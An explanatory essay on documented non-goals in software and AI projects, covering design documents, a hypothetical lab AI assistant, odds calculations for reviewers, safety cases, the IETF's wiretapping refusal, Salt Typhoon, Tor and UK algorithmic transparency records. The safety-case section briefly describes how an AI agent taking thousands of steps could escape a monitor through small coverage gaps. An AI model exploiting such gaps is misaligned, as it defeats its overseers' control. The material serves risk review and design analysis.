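# Documented non-goals in AI projects: stating which capabilities were deliberately not pursued

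## What a documented non-goal is and what a reviewer can learn from one

A non-goal is something a project could plausibly have pursued but explicitly decided not to. Software engineers write non-goals into design documents, the informal papers they circulate before coding, so that colleagues know what the project won't cover. Similar decisions appear outside software under other names. Engineers who set internet standards have declined to build certain functions into them, companies have listed products they would not make, biologists have announced experiments they would not run, and AI developers have kept some kinds of material out of a model's training.

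A reviewer is anyone who judges a project's risk from outside the team, such as an ethics board, a funder, a regulator, an auditor, a journal or an independent researcher. Reviewers usually know a good deal about what the team wants to make but little about what it has ruled out. A published non-goal can shorten the list of risks they examine. It can also mislead them, because a sentence like "we do not plan to build this" takes almost no effort to write.

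### Non-goals in software design

Malte Ubl's essay *Design Docs at Google* distinguishes non-goals from negated goals. A non-goal has to be something the team could reasonably have wanted. "The system shouldn't crash" is only an ordinary goal phrased as a negative. Every team wants it, so a reader learns nothing about the project from seeing it listed.

Ubl's example is ACID compliance in a database. ACID stands for atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, four guarantees about transactions, which are groups of changes that belong together. A bank transfer, for example, subtracts money from one account and adds it to another. Atomicity means that both changes happen or neither does. Consistency means that the result obeys the rules for the data, such as a limit below which no account may fall. Isolation keeps two simultaneous transfers from corrupting each other, and durability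 means that a finished transfer survives a power cut. These guarantees can slow a database down, so a team building one to count clicks on a website might sensibly do without them, and anyone reviewing the design would want to know whether it did.

Ubl then adds an important qualification for risk. A team that has made ACID compliance a non-goal may still choose a design that provides it, as long as this doesn't interfere with the real goals. In a design document, then, a non-goal is a property the team will not work for or give anything up for, though the system may still end up having it. Ubl's earlier *Design docs* (2015), a design document about design documents, illustrates this, presumably as a joke. Its non-goals include being suitable for designs other than software, "such as the design of a design doc".

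A non-goal may mean only that a team won't aim for a capability, not that it will actively keep it out. This is harmless in a database, but when the capability is dangerous, a reviewer needs to know which the team means. The two can differ widely in AI because developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than defining them beforehand, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A team may sincerely have no interest in a model that writes malicious code and still find that it has trained one.

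Software architects use the term "ban" for the stronger meaning, a decision that a certain element will not appear in the design or the code. Keim, Hey and colleagues summarise an older classification by Kruchten that includes bans in *A Taxonomy for Design Decisions in Software Architecture Documentation*. According to *One Size Fits All?* (2026), a comparison of templates for recording architectural decisions, bans are meant to prevent incompatibility or technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes expensive). Keim and colleagues widen the idea to include bans on tools or ways of working, for instance for legal reasons.

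They also describe how checking a ban differs from checking that something exists. To confirm that a component exists, you only have to find it. To confirm a rule such as "no dependencies between microservices" (the small separate programs that make up some large systems), you have to identify the dependencies and test them against the rule. Verifying a non-goal requires this longer check, which an outsider can complete only with access to the whole system.

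### Limitations, out-of-scope uses, restrictions and conditional promises

In this invented example, a university chemistry group is building Retort, an AI assistant that reads published papers and suggests experiments. The group's laboratory has robots that can mix, heat and measure, and connecting Retort to them would be a natural next step. The group decides to make operating the robots a non-goal, so chemists will run the experiments that Retort suggests.

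Retort also misreads tables in old scanned papers. The group would fix this if it could, so it is a limitation. If a fix became available and the group decided that old papers weren't worth the trouble, the same gap would become a non-goal, even though the software hadn't changed. A reviewer can find the gap by testing the system, but has to rely on what the group has written down to learn about the decision behind it.

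An out-of-scope use is one that a finished system may be able to serve but that its makers say they did not make it for. For example, the group made Retort for research chemists and warns readers not to rely on it for dosage advice. A visitor who asks how much of a medicine to give a child might still get an answer. Because the ability may well exist, a risk reviewer has to count it.

The group's terms of service forbid anyone to use Retort for help in making illegal drugs. This is a use restriction, which limits what customers or users may do but not what the group may build. If anything, it suggests that Retort could help, since there would otherwise be little reason for the rule.

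The group also promises to halt the release if tests show that Retort gives an untrained person substantial help in making a nerve agent. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or hold back only if a stated condition is met. Until a test shows this, the group continues its work, which may bring the system closer to the threshold. The non-goal about robots, by contrast, applies from the day the group adopts it, regardless of test results.

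Everyday wording can obscure these differences. "Retort does not give medical advice" could mean that the model is bad at it, that the makers advise against it, that the terms forbid it, or that the group decided never to develop the ability. A reviewer would draw a different conclusion from each, but cannot tell from the wording alone which one the group meant.

### Why a team would publish one

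The oldest use of non-goals is within the project team. Slatkin (2016), in *Building robust software with rigorous design documents*, calls tracking them the primary way to prevent scope creep, the gradual growth of a project beyond its original purpose. Slatkin would list metrics the team won't track, features it won't support and future functions it isn't considering yet. Slatkin expects the list to grow during peer review, as colleagues' questions bring up more areas to rule out. Ubl (2015) adds that having to fill in the list forces authors to make scope decisions they might otherwise put off.

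Some projects publish their non-goals. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers, has a template for proposed changes that includes a heading for non-goals, on the grounds that listing them "helps to focus discussion and make progress". One published proposal, *KEP-1659*, covers the standard labels that record where a machine sits in a network of data centres. It rules out adding new functions that use the labels, so a reader who wants to argue about such functions can see that they are outside the proposal's scope.

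A non-goal helps a risk reviewer decide where to focus. An ethics board that reads Retort's can spend less time on robots starting fires and more on whether a tired chemist might follow a bad suggestion. The board still has to ask how the group keeps Retort away from the robots, but it may not need a full study of robot safety. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed schemes for documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of documentation in use. They stress that records matter most when an auditor examines how an organisation governs its work, because analysis of the system itself cannot produce that information. A decision not to build something is a clear example of such information.

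The public also has an interest, which in Retort's case means the laboratory's neighbours and anyone who might build on the group's software. But Winecoff and Bogen report that many public model cards, the summary sheets developers publish alongside models, lack details about out-of-scope uses.

Publication also makes later changes in policy visible. If the group connects Retort to the robots next year, anyone with a dated copy of the statement can see that the policy has changed and ask why. People could notice when Google withdrew its list of AI applications it would not pursue because the list was public. Changing course may be sensible, and a team that has written down its earlier reasons can explain which of them no longer hold.

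It is uncertain how much any of this improves outcomes. Winecoff and Bogen found only limited evidence linking documentation directly to better governance. In one study they describe, practitioners who had documentation about a dataset were more likely than those without it to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans. Winecoff and Bogen also found teams copying text from other systems' documentation to save time. A copied non-goal is worse than none, because it records a decision that nobody on the project made.

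### What a usable statement contains

*Document Intentional Non Goals*, a short guide for software maintainers and the AI agents that help them, asks maintainers to write down what they decided against, why, and what would justify reopening the question. Its example is a program that reads its settings from a file. The poor version of the manual mentions only the file, so a reader may think the lack of any other method is an oversight. The better version adds that the maintainers deliberately left out environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), and that support for them should be added once somebody needs to run the program where it can't write a settings file. The guide warns against writing a non-goal for every ordinary omission and reserves them for things that are plausible, have already come up in review, or would take a lot of work to rediscover.

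A documented non-goal states the excluded capability, the reason for excluding it, and the revisit condition (the event or finding that would reopen the decision). That is enough for colleagues, who can check the code. An outside reviewer also needs to know what enforces the exclusion and what evidence the team offers that the enforcement works.

A vague version of Retort's non-goal might read:

> We take laboratory safety seriously and currently have no plans for Retort to control equipment in unsafe ways.

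Almost every phrase leaves an exit. "Currently" could expire tomorrow, "no plans" is compatible with a prototype, and "in unsafe ways" turns the sentence back into a negated goal, since nobody plans to be unsafe. The group could connect Retort to every robot in the building and claim to have kept its word. A usable version is longer:

> Operating laboratory equipment is a non-goal for Retort, whether directly or by sending commands through another program. We excluded it because a chemist can discard a bad suggestion, but a robot that carries out a bad command can start a fire, and nobody is on duty at night. To enforce this, we run Retort on a server with no network connection to the equipment and give it no tool for sending commands. As evidence, our public code includes the full list of tools, and the university safety office inspects the network every three months and publishes the result.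 We will reconsider this non-goal if the laboratory installs a lock that requires a chemist to approve each command, and we will announce any change 60 days before it takes effect.

The advantage of the second version is that a reviewer could show it to be wrong, by finding an extra tool in the code or noticing that an inspection report is missing. The stated reason is useful too. It depends on the laboratory being empty at night, so a reviewer can expect the question to come up again if the group later hires night staff. Winecoff and Bogen note that the rationale for a decision is among the hardest parts of documentation to automate, and that parts people must update by hand can go out of date if no one revises them as the system changes. The quarterly reports at least give reviewers a regular sign of whether this statement is being maintained.

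### How far the statement should move a reviewer

A calculation with hypothetical figures illustrates the value of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts by estimating a 30% chance that a project like Retort will eventually build the excluded capability. Out of 1,000 such projects, the reviewer would expect 300 to build it and 700 not to.

Suppose next that 90% of the projects that won't build the capability would publish a non-goal, and so would 60% of those that will. The 60% could be this high without any dishonesty, because it includes teams that mean what they write but later change their minds, and teams that never thought hard about it. That gives 630 statements from the first group and 180 from the second. Of the 810 projects with a statement, 180 will build the capability, or about 22%. Seeing a statement therefore lowers a reviewer's estimate from 30% to 22%, which is some evidence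 but not enough to dismiss the risk.

Now suppose the reviewer asks for checkable evidence of the kind in the longer statement, and that 90% of the projects that won't build the capability supply it, while only 5% of those that will build it can. The evidence then comes from 630 projects that won't build the capability and 15 that will, so the chance that a project supplying it will build the capability falls to 15 in 645, about 2%.

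Odds make the reason plain. The starting odds of building are 3 to 7. Each piece of information multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how often projects that will build the capability produce that information, divided by how often the others do:

odds afterwards = odds before × (rate among builders ÷ rate among non-builders)

The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or two thirds, for the bare statement and 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or one eighteenth, for the evidence. How sincere the statement sounds doesn't matter, because builders could easily imitate the tone. If 30% of builders could fake the evidence, rather than 5%, the chance would fall only to 12.5%.

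The absence of a stated non-goal can also be informative, depending on how common it is to publish them. In the figures above, 120 of the 190 projects that publish nothing will build the capability, so a missing statement raises the chance to 63%. But if only 9% of non-builders and 6% of builders published non-goals, a missing statement would put the chance at about 31%, close to the reviewer's starting estimate. In a field where few teams write non-goals, it would be a mistake to count a missing one against a project.

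The 5% is the weak point of the calculation because a network inspection shows only that Retort has no connection to the robots today. A group that sincerely excludes the capability this year but builds it next year would also pass. The low figure is reasonable only if the review covers a short period, the barrier would be costly or conspicuous to remove, or somebody keeps checking. For a single inspection over a five-year horizon, the figure should be much closer to the 60% for the statement alone.

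### From a non-goal to a claim in a safety case

A non-goal records an intention, but regulators and developers often want something firmer, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, which are statements that are true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which connect the evidence to the claims. "We decided not to let Retort operate equipment" describes the group's decision, so to use it in a safety case, the group would have to rewrite it as a claim about the system, such as "Retort cannot send commands to laboratory equipment".

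Lee and colleagues call claims of this type capability-limited and divide them by the source of the limit. Some rest on controls, which are design choices around the model. The system has no access to a network or database, can call only approved tools, cannot send commands to machinery, or handles only text. Other claims rest on the model itself, because it lacks certain knowledge, has no goals that outlast a session, or has a trained tendency to refuse. If a separate filter blocks the request, the claim rests on a control, even though the user sees the same message as when the model refuses.

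A missing capability and a trained refusal need different evidence. An inspector can confirm that Retort has no network connection by examining the cables, the configuration and the tool list. If the group had connected Retort to the robots and trained it to decline to use them, inspection would show very little, and the group would need adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model do what it should refuse. Such tests can find a failure, but a more skilled tester might find one that they missed. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, a paper from the company Mashin that argues for limits in a system's architecture, describes the contrast as between "impossible" and "unlikely", and shows how small gaps add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which a system can act, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real actions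 are seldom independent, so the exact figure means little, but an agent that takes thousands of steps has many chances to escape the monitor through even a small gap.

Exclusion by design also has weaknesses. It makes an action impossible only while the configuration stays as the inspector saw it, and only by the route that the designers closed. Retort could write out a robot's instructions as text, and a chemist in a hurry could paste them into the machine without reading them. This could cause the fire that the exclusion was supposed to prevent, even though the claim about commands would still be true.

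Updates make the choice between the two matter more. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models from outside suppliers, who may change them without notice. If Retort runs on such a model, each update puts any claim about refusal in doubt until somebody repeats the tests, but doesn't affect the missing network connection. Lee and colleagues' review of 112 studies found that at most about a tenth linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. A non-goal with a revisit condition and a regular check supplies a small part of that link.

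### The objection that such statements are for show

McCann makes a case that a rule about something a system cannot do is worthless. McCann draws one boundary around everything a system can do and another around everything its rules cover. The rules govern real capabilities where the two areas overlap. Risk comes from capabilities outside the rules, and McCann calls rules about capabilities the system lacks "theater".

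McCann's example is an AI agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information, including credit card numbers, which the agent can't access. The agent retrieves other sensitive records from the database, puts them in a web address and sends them out through the browser, which nobody monitors. The credit card rule prevents nothing, but it would look like protection on a compliance checklist.

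McCann concedes that rules for missing capabilities can have legitimate uses, such as signalling an organisation's values, satisfying a regulator or preparing for capabilities it expects to have later. McCann's worry is that such rules give a false sense of coverage. This seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to many published lists. If Retort's makers promised that it would never fly a drone or launch a missile, the promises would be true but useless, and they might distract a reader from the chemistry. The requirement that a non-goal be something the project could plausibly have pursued is meant to exclude such padding.

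The objection is much weaker against an enforced non-goal. McCann's own remedy is to restrict what a system can do, because no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour will comply with a policy (a consequence of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation). Leaving out the connection to the robots is such a restriction. The group omitted the capability deliberately, and anyone tempted to add it can read the explanation in the published statement. But preparing for later capabilities is a good defence only if the statement remains in force when the capability comes within reach, and if somebody would notice if it didn't.

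### Five questions for each case

A reviewer can put the same questions to any published non-goal, and each of the eight cases that follow answers them:

1. What did the project exclude?
2. What reason did it give?
3. What enforced the exclusion?
4. What could an outsider check?
5. What happened afterwards?

The first four questions correspond to parts of a usable statement, and a careful team can answer them on the day it publishes. The fifth takes years to answer, but only its answer can show whether the team followed its revisit condition. A team may reopen its decision when the stated event occurs, or it may drop the exclusion without mentioning the condition.

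## Internet engineering: the refusal to design for wiretapping, and Tor's list of non-goals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let computers and networks from different makers work together. It publishes them in a numbered series of memos called Requests for Comments (RFCs). In May 2000, the IETF announced in RFC 2804 that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when creating or maintaining its standards (IETF, 2000).

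### The request and the public debate

In the late 1990s, telephone calls were starting to move onto the internet, and an IETF working group was writing a standard for how the parts of a distributed phone switch would communicate. Makers of telephone equipment traditionally built in wiretapping features, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards bodies had included them in their standards. Some members of the working group asked about doing the same, and the IETF refused. The refusal counts as a real non-goal because the IETF could easily have followed the telephone industry.

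The IETF had never designed such a feature, and its managers set up a public mailing list called Raven to consult everyone before letting the working group go ahead. On 11 October 1999, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the standards process, told the list that the entire IETF should decide, in a message quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions between the IETF and governments' policies*. Close to 500 people subscribed, and about a tenth of them posted.

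The full membership then met in Washington, where 29 people spoke. Some said that governments have no right to wiretap at all. Others argued pragmatically that "it will be done somewhere, best have it done where the technology was developed". Many spoke against adding the features and very few spoke strongly for them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands. The IESG and the Internet Architecture Board, a second IETF committee, then wrote the policy.

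### What the IETF meant by wiretapping

Legal definitions of wiretapping were too loose to apply to a technical design, so the IETF wrote its own. Wiretapping occurs when information that one party sends to others over the internet also reaches a third party, and four conditions hold:

1. The sender doesn't know about the third party.
2. None of the recipients knows about the delivery to the third party.
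3. The sender would normally expect only the recipients, or people obliged to keep the information in confidence, to see it.
4. The third party is deliberately targeting the sender or a recipient.

Reading a public newsgroup is not wiretapping because it does not meet the third condition, and a recipient forwarding a private email does not meet the second. Monitoring a large population at random does not meet the fourth, but filtering the results afterwards to pick out particular people would make it wiretapping. Using a pen register, which records whom someone calls but not what they say, is also wiretapping because callers expect the telephone company to keep its accounting records private.

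This non-goal is defined more carefully than most published ones. The definition applies whether or not a wiretap is legal, so an engineer can test a proposed feature against the four conditions without knowing which country will use it or whether a court has approved the wiretap.

### The reasons

The IETF's first reason for refusing was that it was the wrong forum. Its standards apply worldwide but interception laws differ by country, so it thought a body with authority in a single jurisdiction could serve those laws better. Because internet traffic crosses networks under many owners and legal systems, the IETF preferred to make connections as free of security loopholes as it could.

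The IETF concluded that a wiretapping function lowers a system's security even when nobody is using it. A wiretap has to work without alerting its target, so a system that allows wiretapping can guarantee privacy only while the function is off. In an encrypted conference call, for example, the participants share a key that lets them decode each other's speech. To permit a wiretap, the designers would have to ensure that the participants could never tell who else had received the key. The extra function also makes the system more complex, which raises the risk of accidental flaws, and somebody has to guard access to the wiretap.

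The IETF also doubted that new features were necessary. Existing diagnostic functions could already copy unencrypted traffic between two fixed points, and the IETF thought this would be enough in many cases. It saw no engineering solution for traffic that users encrypted themselves. A competent target who suspected surveillance could also evade it without encryption, for instance by using internet cafés. Of the IETF's reasons, the claim that existing functions were enough has weakened the most, because encryption now protects most web traffic and those functions reveal less.

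The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is morally wrong, because its members disagreed and no protocol can detect whether an act is moral. Basing the refusal on engineering grounds presumably helped people with opposite views of government surveillance accept the same policy.

### What the policy did not forbid

The refusal applied only to the IETF's own standards. Companies remained free to build interception equipment, other standards bodies could specify it, and network operators could use existing tools. The IETF encouraged anyone who designed a wiretapping mechanism to publish it, so that as many people as possible could look for weaknesses.

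The IETF enforces the policy through its ordinary procedure, since a working group cannot issue a standard without the IESG's approval. Outsiders can check compliance by reading the standards and mailing lists, which are public.

The IETF did not say what would lead it to revisit the policy, though phrases such as "presently seen requirements" suggest that it expected circumstances to change. No later RFC has replaced the policy.

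### How others built the capability

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires US telephone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out court-approved wiretaps. By 2004 the European standards institute ETSI, the mobile-phone standards group 3GPP and the cable industry's PacketCable project had all published interception requirements or specifications. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004), published as RFC 3924, cites all three and describes how Cisco, a major maker of network equipment, would support wiretaps.

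A wiretap under Cisco's architecture begins when a court order reaches the internet provider. Authorised staff enter the target's identity and the wiretap's duration into a server called a mediation device. The server instructs a router at the edge of the network to copy the relevant packets. This router already carries the target's traffic, so there is no detour that a technically skilled target might notice. The router sends the copies to the server, which puts them into the format the country requires and passes them to the police or intelligence agency. If the mediation device fails, the wiretap expires automatically so that it can't outlast its legal authority.

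The instruction to the router travels over SNMPv3, a general protocol for managing network equipment that the IETF had standardised. The IETF had therefore supplied part of the wiretapping system without adding a wiretapping function to any of its protocols. It had foreseen this kind of reuse in 2000, when it observed that people use effective tools for purposes their designers never intended.

Baker and colleagues published their paper in the same series of memos as the IETF's refusal, but this conflicts with the refusal less than it seems to. According to an IESG note on the first page, the paper is not a candidate for any kind of standard, and the decision to publish it was not based on an IETF review of its security. The paper also refers readers to RFC 2804 for the reasons such architectures are left to vendors. Fred Baker, the first author, chaired the IETF when it issued that policy.

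Publication did allow outsiders to question the design. When an early draft appeared in 2003, Donelan (2003) asked other network operators, in *Cisco Support for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, whether anyone had obtained real requirements from the FBI, and whether the architecture would work or would just sell more Cisco equipment. The design document acknowledged the main danger, describing the mediation device as "a prime target for attacks".

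### Salt Typhoon as a test of the security argument

On 5 October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of US broadband providers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) cited the report five days later in a letter to the heads of Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. That November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests.

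This is good evidence for part of the IETF's argument. The IETF had warned that anyone who builds a wiretap must also protect access to it, and that someone will eventually exploit a weakness. Wiretap systems are also unusually attractive to spies. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), these systems hold requests to monitor suspected criminals and spies, so a foreign intelligence service that reads the requests may learn which of its agents the US has discovered.

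The episode gives much less support to the claim that a wiretapping function weakens the rest of a network. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems were not necessarily the hackers' way in. At two of the victims, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. Elsewhere the hackers exploited flaws in Cisco routers, and many of the breached systems kept too few logs of device activity. The official did not rule out that a wiretap system was the entry point at some carriers, but nobody has publicly identified such a case.

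Other weaknesses had nothing to do with wiretaps. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, including one involving SS7, an old protocol that the networks use to exchange signals. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but not to gain access.

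It is hard to measure how much interception systems add to the danger, because US law leaves no similar carriers without them for comparison. Without the wiretap systems, the hackers could probably still have taken the call records, and perhaps some of the private communications, because a phone company handles both in the course of its business. But they could not have stolen the wiretap requests from those systems, so that theft is the harm that can most safely be attributed to the interception requirement.

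Agencies that receive the intercepted data face the same problem. Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*, reports that hackers, whom several news outlets linked to China, entered an FBI system through an outside vendor. The system held pen-register data and personal details of people under investigation. The weakness was outside the telephone network, so keeping wiretaps out of internet protocols could not have prevented the breach.

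US regulators have disagreed over whether CALEA, the law that requires carriers to provide wiretap access, also requires them to secure it. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliges carriers to protect their networks from unlawful interception, but later revoked the ruling by two votes to one, Jacobs reports in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty*. The commission's chairman argued that the ruling stretched the law beyond what Congress intended. The majority preferred voluntary measures, though carriers must still build in the capability to wiretap.

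### The objection that someone else will build it

The pragmatists in Washington correctly predicted that somebody would build internet wiretapping whatever the IETF decided. On this view, the refusal spared the IETF responsibility for wiretapping but left the work to people who might do it less well. The IESG's disclaimer on the Cisco paper gives this objection some support. The IETF wanted outsiders to examine wiretapping designs, but when Cisco offered one, the RFC Editor published it at its own discretion and the IETF declined to vouch for it.

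Salt Typhoon is not evidence of whether an IETF design would have been safer, because no such design existed to compare. An IETF design might have had fewer flaws, but it would also have spread more widely, since equipment makers all over the world follow IETF standards. A wiretapping function in a common protocol could have reached countries where no law required it and no court supervised its use, while a separate product mainly affects the networks that install it. That wider spread seems a good enough reason for a body with the IETF's reach to refuse, even when refusing does not stop the capability from existing.

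The IETF kept its own non-goal while others built the wiretapping capability. Its policy is strong evidence that a new internet protocol standard contains no deliberate wiretapping feature, but almost no evidence about whether a US phone company can intercept calls. The company must be able to do so whatever the IETF decides, so the likelihood ratio in the odds calculation above would be close to one.

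### Tor's non-goals as a guide for attackers and reviewers

Reviewers can tell from the IETF's policy which function should be absent. They can also learn from a list of non-goals which attacks a system isn't built to stop. *Tor*, a 2004 paper by Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, includes such a list. Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom. A user's software wraps each message in layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of servers called relays. Each relay removes one layer and learns only which computer the message came from and which it goes to next, so no single relay can link the user to the destination.

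Tor's designers wanted a simple system that people could run, and they deferred several goals that others had already met or that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppose a journalist uses Tor to send documents to a newspaper's website. Each of the four non-goals corresponds to a different way this could go wrong.

**Not peer-to-peer.** Some rival designs had every user's computer relay traffic for others, with thousands of short-lived servers and no central control. Tor's designers found the idea appealing but thought it had too many open problems. Tor instead depends on a small group of well-known directory servers that list the approved relays. A reviewer should therefore ask what would happen if someone took over those servers and, for instance, showed the journalist a different list from everyone else's.

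**Not secure against end-to-end attacks.** Someone who can watch both the journalist's connection and the newspaper's may notice, despite the encryption, that a large burst of data leaves one just before a similar burst reaches the other. In an intersection attack, an observer notes who was online each time a document arrived and gradually narrows the list of possible senders. Dingledine and colleagues state that Tor does not protect against an adversary who can watch the entire network.

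Even an adversary that ran only a tenth of the relays would control both ends of about one chain in 100, if the software chose each chain's first and last relays independently at random. Like the small gap in McCann's monitor, this risk adds up over many chains, so a reviewer would want to know how often the journalist's software picks a new chain.

Tor does not do protocol normalisation, which means it hides where a message comes from but doesn't remove identifying details from its contents. A web browser sends details about itself that may identify the journalist to the newspaper's site, and "Tor: The Second-Generation Onion Router" tells users who want to avoid this to add a separate filtering program. Tor's designers kept the two jobs separate partly because some people want to hide from the network but still log in to a site under their own name. A reviewer must therefore examine the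 browser and the filter as well as Tor.

**Tor was not steganographic.** Steganography means concealing that a message exists, and Tor was not designed to hide who was connected to it. The journalist's internet provider couldn't read the documents, but it could see that the journalist was using Tor, and a government could block the connection or treat it as suspicious.

These statements need less outside proof than a promise not to build something. A developer has little to gain from falsely admitting a weakness, and anyone who doubts the admission can try the attack on the freely available code. But the second item is close to a limitation, since Tor's designers would have welcomed a good solution. They left out partial defences, such as delaying messages or adding dummy traffic, because these were too slow or used too much bandwidth for the protection they gave. They said they would reconsider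 if a proven and convenient design improved anonymity against a realistic adversary. The IETF's policy has no such revisit condition.

Tor's developers later took up the fourth non-goal, as censors learned to recognise and block the network. They introduced bridges, which are entry relays left out of the public list, and then pluggable transports, which are add-on programs that disguise the traffic between the user and the bridge. One of these, obfs4, makes the traffic look like random data, and another, Snowflake, uses the same technology as video calls in a web browser. Bridges and transports are optional, and a journalist who connects without them is still visible as a Tor user. They disguise only the first part of the route, so someone who can watch both ends may still be able to match the timing of the traffic.

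## Public forms that ask what an AI system is not for

Tor's designers listed their non-goals voluntarily. Governments and AI companies have since produced forms with a space for similar statements, so teams that would never have raised the subject have to write something. Most of their answers describe out-of-scope uses of the finished system rather than capabilities its makers chose not to build. Some of the people who fill in these forms never decided to exclude anything.

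### The UK standard and its scope field

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which British public bodies describe the algorithms they use in decisions about people. The government first published it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also requires it of arm's-length bodies (public agencies partly independent of ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The government only recommends the form to the rest of the public sector, such as local councils.

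A body in scope must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. This includes models that score benefit claimants and chatbots on government websites. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on how it is used than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record when archivists run it on old papers, but it may need one when a department runs it on application forms, because applicants whose handwriting it misreads could lose out.

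The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) divides each record into two tiers: a plain summary for the general public, and a second tier for specialists such as journalists, academics and civil society groups. The "scope" field is in the second tier. In the 2022 edition, reproduced in OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022), teams use this field to describe "what it has been designed for and what it has not been designed for". They can also list excluded purposes to prevent misconceptions. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that the Government Digital Service refined the prompts for each field in version 4. A scope field still appears in records updated since then.

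No law requires any of this, but Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the government enforces the standard through its spending controls. He said that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool in scope (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Under the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a team that answers "no" when asked to commit has to explain why, but does not automatically lose the money. Either way, the control checks whether a team will publish a record, so a team could satisfy it with a record whose scope field excludes nothing.

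A missing record is also hard to interpret. The Government Digital Service had published 59 records by May 2025, and *Document type*, an undated page of the GOV.UK publishing system, gives a count of 155. Nobody can say what share of government tools these records cover because, as Murray acknowledged, no single mandatory mechanism counts all the tools. The agency's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. This does not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that departments identified later.

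### What teams write in the field

The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), contains a fictional example in which a council uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. In the scope field, the council explains that the tool handles the main annual round, while staff will process admissions during the school year by hand. The exclusion is useful because the same software could plausibly do both jobs. A family that moves house in January can tell that a person will handle its application. But the council doesn't give a reason for the limit or say what would stop staff from using the tool in January anyway.

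The Public Sector Fraud Authority's record for its *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* was last updated in May 2026. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to draft assessments of how people might defraud a government scheme. In the scope field, the authority states that the tool produces drafts from a defined set of documents, that qualified assessors will review and amend them, and that only selected groups have access so far. The authority doesn't name any use for which the tool was not designed.

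The record states exclusions in other fields. Under "provided information", the authority explains that the output "would not be a final submission". Under "required training", it mentions terms of use that forbid uploading personal information, and under "impact assessment" it adds that the tool is not intended to process personal data. A reviewer who read only the scope field would miss these exclusions.

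Most of the five questions put to each case can be answered for the personal data exclusion. The authority excludes personal data because uploaded documents may contain people's names and language models can return personal data unpredictably. To enforce the exclusion, it runs software that detects and blanks out names, addresses and phone numbers before the documents reach GPT-5.2. Outsiders can't test this because the tool is behind a government login, but they can compare the authority's own entries. The authority lists staff and author names among the contents of its guidance documents, then states that it scanned those documents and removed personal data, so it is unclear whether any names remain. By the May 2026 update, the tool had 143 users, all bound by the rule against uploading personal information.

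*GOV.UK Chat*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a chatbot that helps people find their way around government services. DSIT designed the chatbot to use only GOV.UK content in its answers, and instructs the underlying language model to ignore its earlier training. This limit would matter to users, since someone asking about tax wants the official rule rather than unofficial advice. But the instruction is a weak safeguard, because the model needs its training to understand the question and can't set all of it aside. DSIT controls which pages the system looks up, but it can only instruct the model not to add anything else. To check whether the limit holds, a reviewer would have to ask questions that GOV.UK doesn't answer and examine the responses.

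For some tools, an informative exclusion is easy to identify. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that the department uses to assess the fraud risk of requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. A department with such a score might be tempted to reuse it when reviewing the same person's later payments, so ruling that out would give claimants useful information. A sentence such as "this tool does not replace our commitment to fairness" would not rule out any use.

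### Tools dropped before a pilot

Departments do not have to publish a record until a tool reaches its pilot, or "beta", phase. The guidance recommends starting the record during design, but these early records stay inside government, and a tool that never reaches a pilot needs no published record. If a department withdraws a tool that already has a published record, it marks the tool as retired and the entry stays online. The policy requires the department to update only the tool's phase, so it can leave out why it withdrew the tool.

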